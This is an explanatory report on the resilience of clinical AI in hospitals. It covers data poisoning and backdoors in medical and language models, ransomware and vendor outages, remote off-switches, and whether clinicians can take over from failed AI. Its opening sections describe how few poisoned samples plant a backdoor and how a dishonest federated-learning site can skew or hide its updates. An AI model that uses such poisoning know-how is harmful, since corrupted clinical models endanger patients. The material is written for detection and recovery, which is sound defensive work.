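The dangerous combination was ibuprofen with warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding. Yang and colleagues compared poisoned and normal versions on three sets of medical exam questions. The poisoned versions scored between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher than the normal ones. The largest drop is more than the "minor decline" the researchers describe, but a hospital could not tell from it what had gone wrong. It would find the problem by asking the model a few direct questions about warfarin, because this attack needed no trigger.

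### How many samples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 they did not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. More clean data gave little protection, probably because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so the model can't learn from it to ignore the trigger.

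The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to teach an agent to make hidden calls to other software. None succeeded with fewer than 750 examples, and success became common only at about 1,000.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned text made up at most 0.01% of the data, and the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after such training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a round of unpoisoned training on people's preferences deactivated a backdoor planted earlier. A hospital cannot rely on this, because the same attacker may be able to poison the later round too.

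Errors that affect a whole group depend instead on the share of the group's labels that the attacker changes, as in the X-ray experiments. This is because the clean data contain other patients from that group, whose correct labels contradict the false ones.

### Eight scenarios and their time to discovery

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues drew on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks on clinical AI (*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026). They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough for an attack, with success rates typically of at least 60%.

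| Target | How the attacker gets in | Estimated time to discovery | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | Hospital image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | False feedback on its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating room scheduler | False feedback on its schedules | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Shared pathology model | One dishonest hospital | More than a year | Medium |
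| Models trained on AI-written notes | Fake patients with scripted histories | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Altered records of past transplants | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage | Altered records of past crises | More than a year | Low |
| Commercial base model | The vendor's training process | More than a year | Medium |

The sample counts come from experiments, most of which did not test clinical systems. In the paper's evidence summary, for instance, the entry on "clinical documentation and diagnosis" uses results from standard language datasets, and the entry on models shared between hospitals uses results from a simulation.

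The paper acknowledges that its discovery times are based on judgement, although a later summary lists 6 to 12 months among the "empirical findings". It describes no real incident in which the delay could be measured. The estimates are a sensible reason to keep records for longer than a year, but they do not show how long discovery usually takes.

The pneumonia scenario also applies a result about triggers to a group-wide error. It assumes that 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million could make a model miss pneumonia in patients of a certain age or sex. If 5% of the images came from that group and a tenth of those showed pneumonia, there would be 5,000 such cases, and 250 false labels would be 5% of them. Kulkarni and colleagues had to change far more than that before the miss rate among young patients exceeded the average. The attack is more plausible if it depends on an added trigger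 or if the targeted group is very small.

To detect poisoning, Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models side by side, including the two previous versions of the same model, and investigating when they start to disagree about a particular group. Nobody has tested this in clinical use. It is also weak against slow attacks. If a model is retrained monthly and the poisoning began nine months ago, the two previous versions are poisoned too. A comparison with a much older version, or with another vendor's model trained on different data, would be more informative.

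### Model files, updates and feedback

An attacker who can replace a model file can tamper with the model without touching its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model still performed well on other medical tasks. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned training left unusually large weights, but a hospital can recognize them only if it has a clean version of the model for comparison. A simpler check is to compare the file's hash with one that the vendor supplied through a separate channel.

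A matching hash and a valid digital signature don't protect a hospital if an attacker poisoned the model before the vendor signed it. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one compromised base model could reach 50 to 200 institutions. A hospital can limit the damage by running each update alongside the current version for a few weeks, without showing staff the update's output, and comparing the two versions' results for each patient group. This won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears during the trial. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that ready-made tools for finding backdoors in medical image models are scarce.

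Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback. A hospital may let clinicians rate a language model's answers and then train the model to prefer highly rated ones. In the JMIR scenario, 100 to 200 false ratings among 1,000 to 5,000 teach the model to favour a particular drug. Limiting how many ratings one account can contribute and having a second person check a sample would make this harder.

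### One dishonest hospital in federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling patient data. A coordinator sends the current model to every site. Each site trains the model on its own data and returns the changes to the weights, and the coordinator averages these changes to produce the next version. The process then repeats.

Suppose 20 hospitals take part and 19 of them return a change of 0.1 to a certain weight. The last one is dishonest and wants the average change to be 0.5. It can get this by returning 8.1, because (19 × 0.1 + 8.1) / 20 = 0.5. If the coordinator uses the median instead of the average, the result stays at 0.1.

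This defence works against crude attacks. However, Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers succeeded while keeping their changes within the normal range, presumably because small shifts in many weights can add up. The median can also suppress legitimate differences. For example, a children's hospital would return unusual changes because its patients differ from those elsewhere, and the shared model might then work poorly for children.

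If the coordinator identifies a dishonest site, it has to go back to the version of the model from before the site's first suspect contribution and repeat the training without that site. Removing only the latest contribution is not enough, because the other hospitals have since trained on a model that already contained the earlier ones. Going back and retraining requires a record of what each site sent in each round, which some privacy protections prevent the coordinator from seeing.

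### From freezing to tracing patients

A hospital that suspects poisoning should respond in a particular order, which is based on how poisoning works rather than on trials.

Staff should freeze the model by stopping retraining, feedback and the installation of new versions. In federated learning, they should also stop exchanging model updates with other sites. They should suspend the automatic deletion of old versions, logs and data, because the only clean copy may be the next one due for deletion. Freezing prevents further damage but leaves the suspect model running, so the hospital must decide separately whether to restrict or stop it. If the model is an image classifier and radiologists are available, the hospital should normally stop using its output at once.

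To find the last clean version of a model, the hospital needs a record of each version's file hash, training data, who supplied and labelled those data, alert threshold, test results and dates of use. For a vendor's model, much of this will be available only if the contract requires it. Staff then look for the date when tampered data first arrived and choose a version trained entirely on earlier data.

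Testing old versions of a model until one behaves normally is not a safe way to choose which to restore. Suppose an attacker adds 50 poisoned images a month and the backdoor starts to work at 250. The version trained on 200 would behave normally, but if the hospital restored it and resumed training on the same data, one more month of poisoning would complete the attack.

To roll back to an earlier model, the hospital checks the stored file against a hash kept somewhere the intruder could not reach. It must also restore the threshold and data-processing software that went with that model, since an old model can give wrong results with new settings.

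The hospital should revalidate the old version of the model on current data, because ordinary drift may have made it less accurate. The test labels must come from a source the attacker did not control, so clinicians who had no part in the original labelling should review them. The hospital also has to test the model separately on the affected group. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 confirmed cases from that group. If the group accounts for 5% of cases, a general sample would need about 1,200 confirmed cases to include that many, so staff should collect cases from the group directly.

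The hospital lists every patient the suspect versions assessed, starting with those in the affected group whom the model cleared and whose disease may still be treatable. It also has to find any other model trained on the suspect model's output or on the same data.

### When no clean version is left

Suppose a hospital has built its own model to find lung nodules on chest X-rays. It retrains the model on the first of each month using all the X-rays collected so far, and it deletes each version after six months. Then an employee starts relabelling nodules in women under 50 as normal.

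| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The last version trained only on correct labels goes into use |
| 15 January | The employee begins to change labels |
| 1 February | The first version trained on false labels goes into use |
| 1 July | The hospital deletes the January version |
| 15 October | A radiologist discovers the false labels |

On 15 October the hospital has six stored versions of the model, from May to October, all trained on some false labels. The May version was trained on the fewest, but that does not make it safe. The hospital has no safe version to restore, so it has to withdraw the model. Radiologists go back to reading every X-ray without it.

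If the hospital logged who labelled each image, it can remove or correct everything the employee has labelled since 15 January, retrain from scratch, and validate the result as a new model. Continuing to train the October version on corrected data would be quicker, but the model might retain some of what it learned from the false labels. If the hospital didn't log who labelled each image, radiologists have to check nine months of images.

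The poisoned versions were in use for eight and a half months. If women under 50 had 400 chest X-rays a month, radiologists would need to reread 3,400 images, which would take 34 working days at 100 a day. They should begin with women who smoke or have a persistent cough. The review can still help these patients, because an early lung cancer missed in March may be treatable in October. A review for missed pneumonia would mostly document harm that had already happened.

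If the hospital had kept each version for ten months, it could have returned to the January version. As a rule, it should keep each version for at least the longest expected delay in discovering an attack plus the time between two releases, which is 13 months for a 12-month delay and monthly releases. Because some attacks could go unnoticed for longer, the hospital should also permanently keep the first validated version, together with its training data or a way to reconstruct them.

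### Privacy law and detection

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. HIPAA in the US and the GDPR in the EU restrict how hospitals may use and share patient records, but finding a pattern of tampering can require comparing many patients, sometimes across hospitals. In their most elaborate scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI software writes these accounts into the record, and other models later learn from them. Each visit looks genuine, so only a comparison of many patients would reveal the script.

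The argument is plausible but weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that both laws allow hospitals to process data for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the obstacles as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They do not show that privacy law has delayed the discovery of a real attack.

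Privacy rules protect patients, who tell doctors about addiction, HIV or violence at home because they expect confidentiality. An employer or insurer could use that information against them. A database that combined records from many hospitals to catch attackers would itself be a target for thieves.

Screening patients for suspicious stories would also mostly flag innocent people. If 300 of a million patients are impostors, a program that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 270 impostors and about 10,000 real patients. Many of those real patients would have unusual symptoms, and they are the ones who most need a doctor to believe them.

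Much of the useful investigation doesn't require this kind of screening. File hashes, version records and labelling logs mainly concern software and staff. Hospitals can compare a model's miss rates for each patient group by exchanging totals instead of records, although totals for very small groups need care because they can identify someone. Hospitals should take these steps before asking for wider access to patients' records.

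The conflict is most serious in federated learning, where hiding each hospital's contribution protects patients but also protects a dishonest site. One compromise would be to store the contributions encrypted and let an independent auditor open them only when there are specific grounds for suspicion. Hospitals would have to agree on this before training starts, because the auditor cannot examine contributions that were never stored.

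## Ransomware, network outages and loss of a vendor

Ransomware can stop a clinical AI system without touching the model. An attacker breaks into a hospital's network, moves to other machines and encrypts their files. Many groups also copy the data first and threaten to publish it if the hospital does not pay. The attacker may not know that the hospital uses AI, but the AI stops working because a system it depends on is unavailable.

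| What the hospital loses | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|
| Patient record | The sepsis score has no data to read and nowhere to display its result |
| Image archive | The stroke classifier receives no scans |
| Login service | Staff cannot open software that is still running |
| Vendor's cloud | Nobody can reach the model, although the hospital's own network works |
| Phones and messaging | Alerts reach nobody |

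The shutdown of systems is the main source of harm in a ransomware attack, whether the attacker forces it or the hospital chooses it to stop the malware from spreading. With a poisoned model, by contrast, a hospital might switch the model off to protect patients. When attackers hit Ireland's public health service in May 2021, the service shut down all its systems to prevent further damage. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that radiotherapy then stopped in every public department.

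### Nine days on paper in Mississippi

On 19 February 2026, ransomware struck the network and Epic patient records of the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which runs seven hospitals and 35 clinics. KIOS's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* reports that the center took all its systems offline until it could confirm they were safe. A day later, the center still did not know how far the intrusion had spread. It closed all 35 clinics and cancelled planned operations and appointments, including those for chemotherapy, but kept its hospitals and emergency departments open.

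Staff at the University of Mississippi Medical Center had no electronic records, Wi-Fi or phone lines for nine days. The center's *‘This has pulled us together’* (2026) describes how one ward kept each patient's chart in a binder and blank forms in an old mailbox. Nurses there recorded every order and dose by hand, and a pharmacist checked prescriptions manually. Staff ran up and down stairs with documents they could no longer send. Many nurses had never charted on paper, and nobody at the center had done so for an extended period in nearly 15 years.

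While the network was still down, cancer department staff turned a conference room into a command center, reviewed patients' charts there and found a secure way to get essential data from vendors. On 23 February they restarted chemotherapy in an infusion clinic that worked entirely offline.

By 27 February the center could open its patient records again. It reopened the clinics on 2 March, with longer hours to fit in postponed appointments (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The attack had delayed about 650 operations. Winona Times' *UMMC revenue tumbled after February cyberattack* reports that February revenue was $34.2 million below the expected $194.1 million, although the center expected to recover some of the shortfall after entering charges that staff had recorded on paper.

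A ransomware group called Medusa claimed responsibility in March for the cyberattack on UMMC and demanded money to keep stolen data private (Dilworth, *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*). UMMC has not said whether the attackers took patient data. Officials confirmed in September that nobody had paid a ransom (Dilworth, 2026, *No ransoms paid in cyberattacks on UMMC and IHL, officials say*).

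The center's leaders say patients continued to receive high-quality care. This is hard to verify, partly because the center suspended its usual audits so that staff could concentrate on patients.

Any sepsis score running inside Epic would have stopped as well, but the lost records mattered more.

Other outages have been much shorter or longer. In October 2026, the University of New Mexico's hospitals diverted ambulances on a Monday and were fully functional by Wednesday (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack* (Hughes, 2026) described a slower recovery in August. After an attack in 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center needed about a month to restore its records and 40 days to restore radiology viewing. A hospital that has prepared only for a one-day outage is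 therefore poorly prepared.

### A faulty update and a cloud failure

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world crashed because of a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested from outside whether US hospitals' internet services still responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). The failed services included 239 directly related to patient care, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. These figures are approximate, because a service that stops responding over the internet may still work inside the hospital.

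Recovery is simpler after a bad update than after an attack, because the data are intact and technicians can return each machine to service as soon as they repair it, without first tracing an intruder.

A hospital can also lose a service when a vendor is attacked. In late April 2021, attackers compromised a cloud service run by Elekta, which makes radiotherapy machines and software. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a cancer department that treated about 260 patients a day at six sites. The department's network, planning software and radiation machines were unharmed. But the cloud service held the record-and-verify system, which checks each treatment against the plan and records it, so treatment stopped at all six sites.

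Two days later, the department began transferring some patients to another hospital with a matching machine. It treated others by loading their plans from files, without the record-and-verify functions.

*AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same incident at Yale New Haven Health, which left more than 200 cancer patients without treatment for over a week. It links attacks on the vendor to disruption at more than 40 health systems. Yale's access to the cloud was cut off as a precaution, to keep the malware from reaching customers. Yale built its own server, and its machines were using it to treat patients within 13 to 20 days.

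### Deaths in attacked hospitals

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on deaths. It links US hospital ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 to insurance claims from Medicare, the public program that mainly covers people over 65. Patient numbers fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

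To measure the effect on deaths, the researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker than those who have left, so they made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state and subtracted the result. At those hospitals, patients still there on the date of the attack were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than those who had already left. At attacked hospitals, the gap was about 4 points.

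Neprash and colleagues estimated that an attack raised the risk of dying in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between patients and their treatment. This is an increase of about a third over the average risk of 3.7%. The estimate was 1.40 points when they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison.

The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 0.4 to 2.1 points and 0.5 to 2.3 points, so the true increase in risk could be from about 10% to 60%. Without the two largest attacks, the first estimate falls to 1.15 points and its interval just includes zero.

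An earlier draft of the study gave a smaller main estimate of 0.77 points, which was not quite statistically significant. It also found no similar increase when it counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. This may be because attacks delayed discharges, so some patients died in hospital who would otherwise have died soon after leaving. The study may also have been too small to detect a real difference over 30 days.

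*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a published study's estimate that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the study period. The estimate leaves out patients without Medicare, and it assumes that the patients it counts would otherwise have survived. Even so, the increase in hospital deaths appears with two different comparison groups, which is good reason to treat downtime as dangerous.

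### Overcrowding at neighbouring hospitals

Patients who cannot use an attacked hospital go elsewhere. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego health system with four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments in another health system, comparing the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks that followed.

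| Measure at the two departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Visits rose by 15% but did not return to their earlier level afterwards, so the attack may not explain the whole rise. The increase was about 10% compared with the average of the periods before and after. The study had no comparison region to show how much of the rise the attack caused. The departments gave stroke patients CT scans as quickly as before, which suggests that they prioritised their most urgent patients while others waited longer or left.

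Evidence on deaths at neighbouring hospitals is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no detectable increase among patients already admitted to hospitals in the same region, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.4. Straw and colleagues cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, in which the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. Such cases are rare, so these percentages probably rest on few patients, but patients in cardiac arrest are far more sensitive to delay than most people already on a ward.

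Short attacks may do less damage. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2017 attack cut admissions at infected English hospitals by about 6%. Dameff and colleagues note that the study found no difference in mortality, but that the attack was halted in less than 24 hours.

Attacks are becoming more common. Dilworth writes that the FBI received 460 ransomware reports about healthcare organizations in 2025, up from 238 in 2024, although better reporting could explain part of the rise. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase since September in attacks using AI tools. The agency considered the attacks faster and cheaper rather than new in kind, and expected good security practice to stop nearly all of them.

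### What dependence on AI adds

A hospital can return to its old way of working if it has only added AI to an existing service, but it may not be able to if it has rebuilt the service around the AI. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, interviewed 35 people who worked on healthcare AI in England, about half of them regulators. They worried about failure cascades, in which one failure spreads quickly through connected parts of a service. One example was a clinic that gets scan results within seconds, while the patient is still in the room, instead of waiting several weeks. If the AI fails or its vendor closes, the clinic cannot simply switch to another product.

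Suppose an eye clinic sees 120 patients a day with AI, but only 40 when specialists have to read every scan. Nine working days without the AI would postpone 720 appointments. If the clinic can then fit in 20 extra patients a day, it needs another 36 working days to catch up. During that time, some patients may lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved.

Macrae's interviews record the failures people feared but don't measure how often those failures happen. But the radiotherapy outage followed the same pattern, because the department had no immediate substitute for one remote service. Macrae recommends "failure isolators", features that reveal a failure and keep it from spreading. For example, the eye clinic could keep enough specialist time free to see the most urgent patients without AI. Its contract could also require the vendor to give notice before closing the service and to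 let the clinic run a copy of the model locally for some months.

Hospitals that share a vendor are less able to help one another during an outage. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) argues that widely used clinical AI should count as infrastructure because one product can fail at many hospitals at once. In San Diego, neighbouring hospitals could take extra patients because their own systems still worked. If every hospital in a region reads scans through the same cloud service, an outage slows them all, so a transfer agreement between them is of little use.

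Patients at home have no nurse nearby to notice that monitoring has stopped. Straw and colleagues found social media posts about a suspended home treatment and about people with diabetes who lost access to glucose sensors. Such posts are weak evidence of how often these disruptions happen, but they revealed problems that academic studies had largely missed. In 2024, Gilbert and colleagues used an imagined ransomware attack on a hospital-at-home platform to explore the risk.

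Suppose a hospital treats 40 people with heart failure at home. Their devices send pulse and oxygen readings to a platform, and an AI model flags patients for a nurse to call. If ransomware takes down the platform, the nurse receives no alerts, which looks the same as a day when everyone is well. The nurse may also lose access to the patients' phone numbers, if they are stored on the platform.

A device at home should alert the patient when it loses contact, and show a phone number that does not depend on the platform. The hospital should print a daily list of patients with their phone numbers, latest readings and main risks. At six minutes a call, one nurse could reach all 40 patients in four hours, starting with the least stable.

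### Isolating parts of the network

A network segment is a part of a network that a firewall separates from the rest, so that staff can cut it off without disconnecting everything. When ransomware hit one hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network in 2020, disconnecting that hospital kept the malware from reaching the others. Siochi and colleagues describe how the hospital's radiologists read images on the scanners' own screens, wrote reports on paper and saved images to discs.

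Segments help only if staff know which ones are clean. An intruder with an administrator's password can pass through a firewall that lets administrators in, so segments also need separate accounts. The Mississippi center did not know how far its intruder had got and had little time to find out, so a full shutdown was reasonable despite the disruption. Dilworth cites a Microsoft report of cases in which Medusa broke in, stole data and launched ransomware within 24 hours.

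Bedside devices should keep working when staff disconnect them from the hospital network. An insulin controller can read its sensor and adjust its pump without the network, and a ventilator can run without patient records. Staff should usually unplug the network cable and leave the power on. They should stop the device only if they suspect the attacker has altered it and they have another treatment ready. Some AI can also run locally. A copy of the stroke classifier on a computer beside the scanner could keep marking scans, and a radiographer could carry the results to the stroke team if the phones were down.

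Working locally can remove safety checks. At the Provision Center for Proton Therapy, ransomware disabled the planning software and phones, but firewalls and a different operating system protected the treatment machines. Staff discovered that the machines could run on their own, and by the end of the week they were treating 40 patients a day. They watched patients through personal webcams, and patients had to consent to treatment without some of the usual safety interlocks.

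Siochi and colleagues warn particularly about treating patients in service mode, which manufacturers intend for engineers. In this mode, staff have to enter the machine's settings by hand, and several automatic checks may be missing. Loading a complete plan from a file avoids the manual entry. At the University of Vermont, staff used checklists for offline treatments and required a physicist to be present. Before an attack, a hospital should find out which functions its devices lose offline and decide who will do the missing checks, because an improvised solution depends on the right person thinking of it.

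### Moving to paper

Paper procedures work only if the information staff need is already on paper or on a computer that the attack cannot reach. When the University of Vermont lost its records, radiotherapy staff had to ask arriving patients for their phone numbers and work out past treatments from conversations and the patients' own calendars.

A ward should regularly print or save a short summary for each patient, including allergies, current drugs, recent results and treatments due that day. Allergies deserve special care because a study cited by Straw and colleagues found that, during downtime, ward staff were unlikely to discover an allergy that nobody had recorded at admission.

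The summary should also include the human check that replaces each AI system when it is unavailable. Without the sepsis score, a nurse might assess temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure at fixed times and call a doctor if a reading crosses a set limit. Rehearsals should run through a change of shift, because a day team may cope well but hand over incomplete notes at night. Whether staff still have the skills to work this way is a separate problem.

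### Restoring services in order of need

A hospital cannot restore every service at once, so it has to consider how long patients can wait for each service and which other services that service depends on. The following order would suit the invented hospital with the sepsis score.

| Order | Service | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean network and login service | Every later step depends on them |
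| 2 | Laboratory, blood bank and pharmacy | Delays can kill within hours |
| 3 | Emergency imaging | Stroke and trauma teams need scans quickly |
| 4 | Patient record | Most other care depends on it |
| 5 | Sepsis score | It needs complete data, and staff can recognize sepsis without it |
| 6 | Billing and research | Patients can wait longest for these |

No study has tested this order, and other hospitals will need a different one. The eye clinic's AI should come back sooner than the sepsis score because the clinic cannot treat most of its patients without the AI. Urgent treatment may also have to start before the network returns, as chemotherapy did in Mississippi.

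*Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* warns that backups of whole applications may contain the ransomware, and that the hospital's security rules may then require them to be quarantined. Staff can work from a separate offline copy of the essential data during the investigation. They also have to check a model's file for tampering before the model returns to use.

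An intact model can still give wrong results after an outage because the record has a gap. Suppose a patient has a fever and low blood pressure on the eighth day of an outage, but the readings exist only on paper. When the sepsis score restarts on the ninth day, it may use normal readings from before the attack and report a low risk. Typing in the paper notes can cause the opposite error if the software stores the time of typing instead of the time of measurement, because a fever from last week then appears to be current.

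After an outage, the hospital should first enter recent vital signs, drugs and results with their original times, and show no score for a patient until the required inputs are complete. Older notes can follow. Analysts should mark the whole outage in the data, or a future model may treat the missing records as nine days in which patients received no antibiotics. At the disconnected hospital in Cleveland's network, staff had to match each patient's images and documents with the rest of the chart, send the images to the archive manually and dictate the reports again.

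### Why a remote off switch may fail

Many hospitals and vendors can switch off an AI system from a central console. This works well when a system's scores drift, but poorly during a network attack. The command may not arrive because the network is down, or the administrator may be unable to log in. If the attacker controls the console, it may show that a system has stopped when it is still running. A device that is disconnected from the network keeps running on its last instructions.

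The CrowdStrike outage showed the same weakness without an attacker. The faulty update reached computers over the internet, but someone had to repair each affected machine by hand. If a hospital has 3,000 affected machines and each takes 10 minutes to repair, 20 technicians working without breaks need 25 hours.

An attacker who gained control of a remote switch could stop every connected pump in a hospital at once. The console should therefore be able to end automatic adjustment but not essential treatment.

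Each device that can injure a patient needs a control that staff can operate at the bedside without a network or a central login. It also needs a stored plan for losing contact, as in the laser surgery example. Staff need to know where the bedside control is and what keeps running after they use it, so hospitals should rehearse with the network cable unplugged.

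## Whether clinicians can take over

Many fallback plans end with a clinician doing the work. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before it takes effect. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports law professor W. Nicholson Price II's argument that oversight already relies too much on this "human in the loop". Taking over is even more demanding for a clinician than reviewing output.

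To take over from a failed AI, a clinician has to notice the failure, still have the skill to do the task, have time for it, and know enough about the patient and what the AI has done. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

### Noticing that the AI is wrong

Training clinicians to question AI does not stop them from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other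 half.

Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) adds that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

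Clinicians can also be misled when the AI marks nothing. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten UK breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small and contained far more AI errors than normal practice would, but it suggests that readers treat an unmarked scan as probably normal. Readers may make the same mistake if the software crashes and stops marking scans, so every scan should show whether the AI has read it.

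### Whether the skill remains

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to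 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the same time may have affected the results. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

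The detection rate with the AI switched on makes these explanations more plausible. It was 25.3%, which is also lower than before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. AI normally raises detection, so a change in patients or workload could explain why both rates were low, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

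A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because identifying them needs no laboratory test.

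| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Ordinary learning during the trial could have hidden some loss among the inexperienced doctors, and three of those seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

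The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would help doctors who give it up permanently, but it would not help much in an outage. Doctors in an outage would have been using AI until shortly before it failed, which is closer to the Polish situation.

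The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at a single centre for three years. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among those who were already good at finding adenomas. However, developers of the AI were on the study team, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Together, the studies give hospitals a reason to measure unaided skill, but they do not show that AI generally destroys it.

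### Time and the backlog

Suppose a hospital receives 400 scans a day. Its AI clears 240 as normal, and radiologists, who can read up to 200 a day, read the other 160. If the AI stops, the backlog grows by 200 scans a day and reaches 600 after three days. Once the AI is working again, the radiologists can read 40 extra scans a day, so they need 15 days to clear the backlog.

More generally, if *A* scans arrive each day, radiologists can read *C* and they have to read *R* when the AI works, then

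days to catch up = days of outage × (*A* − *C*) / (*C* − *R*)

The result depends heavily on spare capacity, as the table shows for a three-day outage.

| Scans radiologists can read per day | Backlog after three days | Spare capacity per day with AI | Days to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 690 | 10 | 69 |
| 200 | 600 | 40 | 15 |
| 240 | 480 | 80 | 6 |

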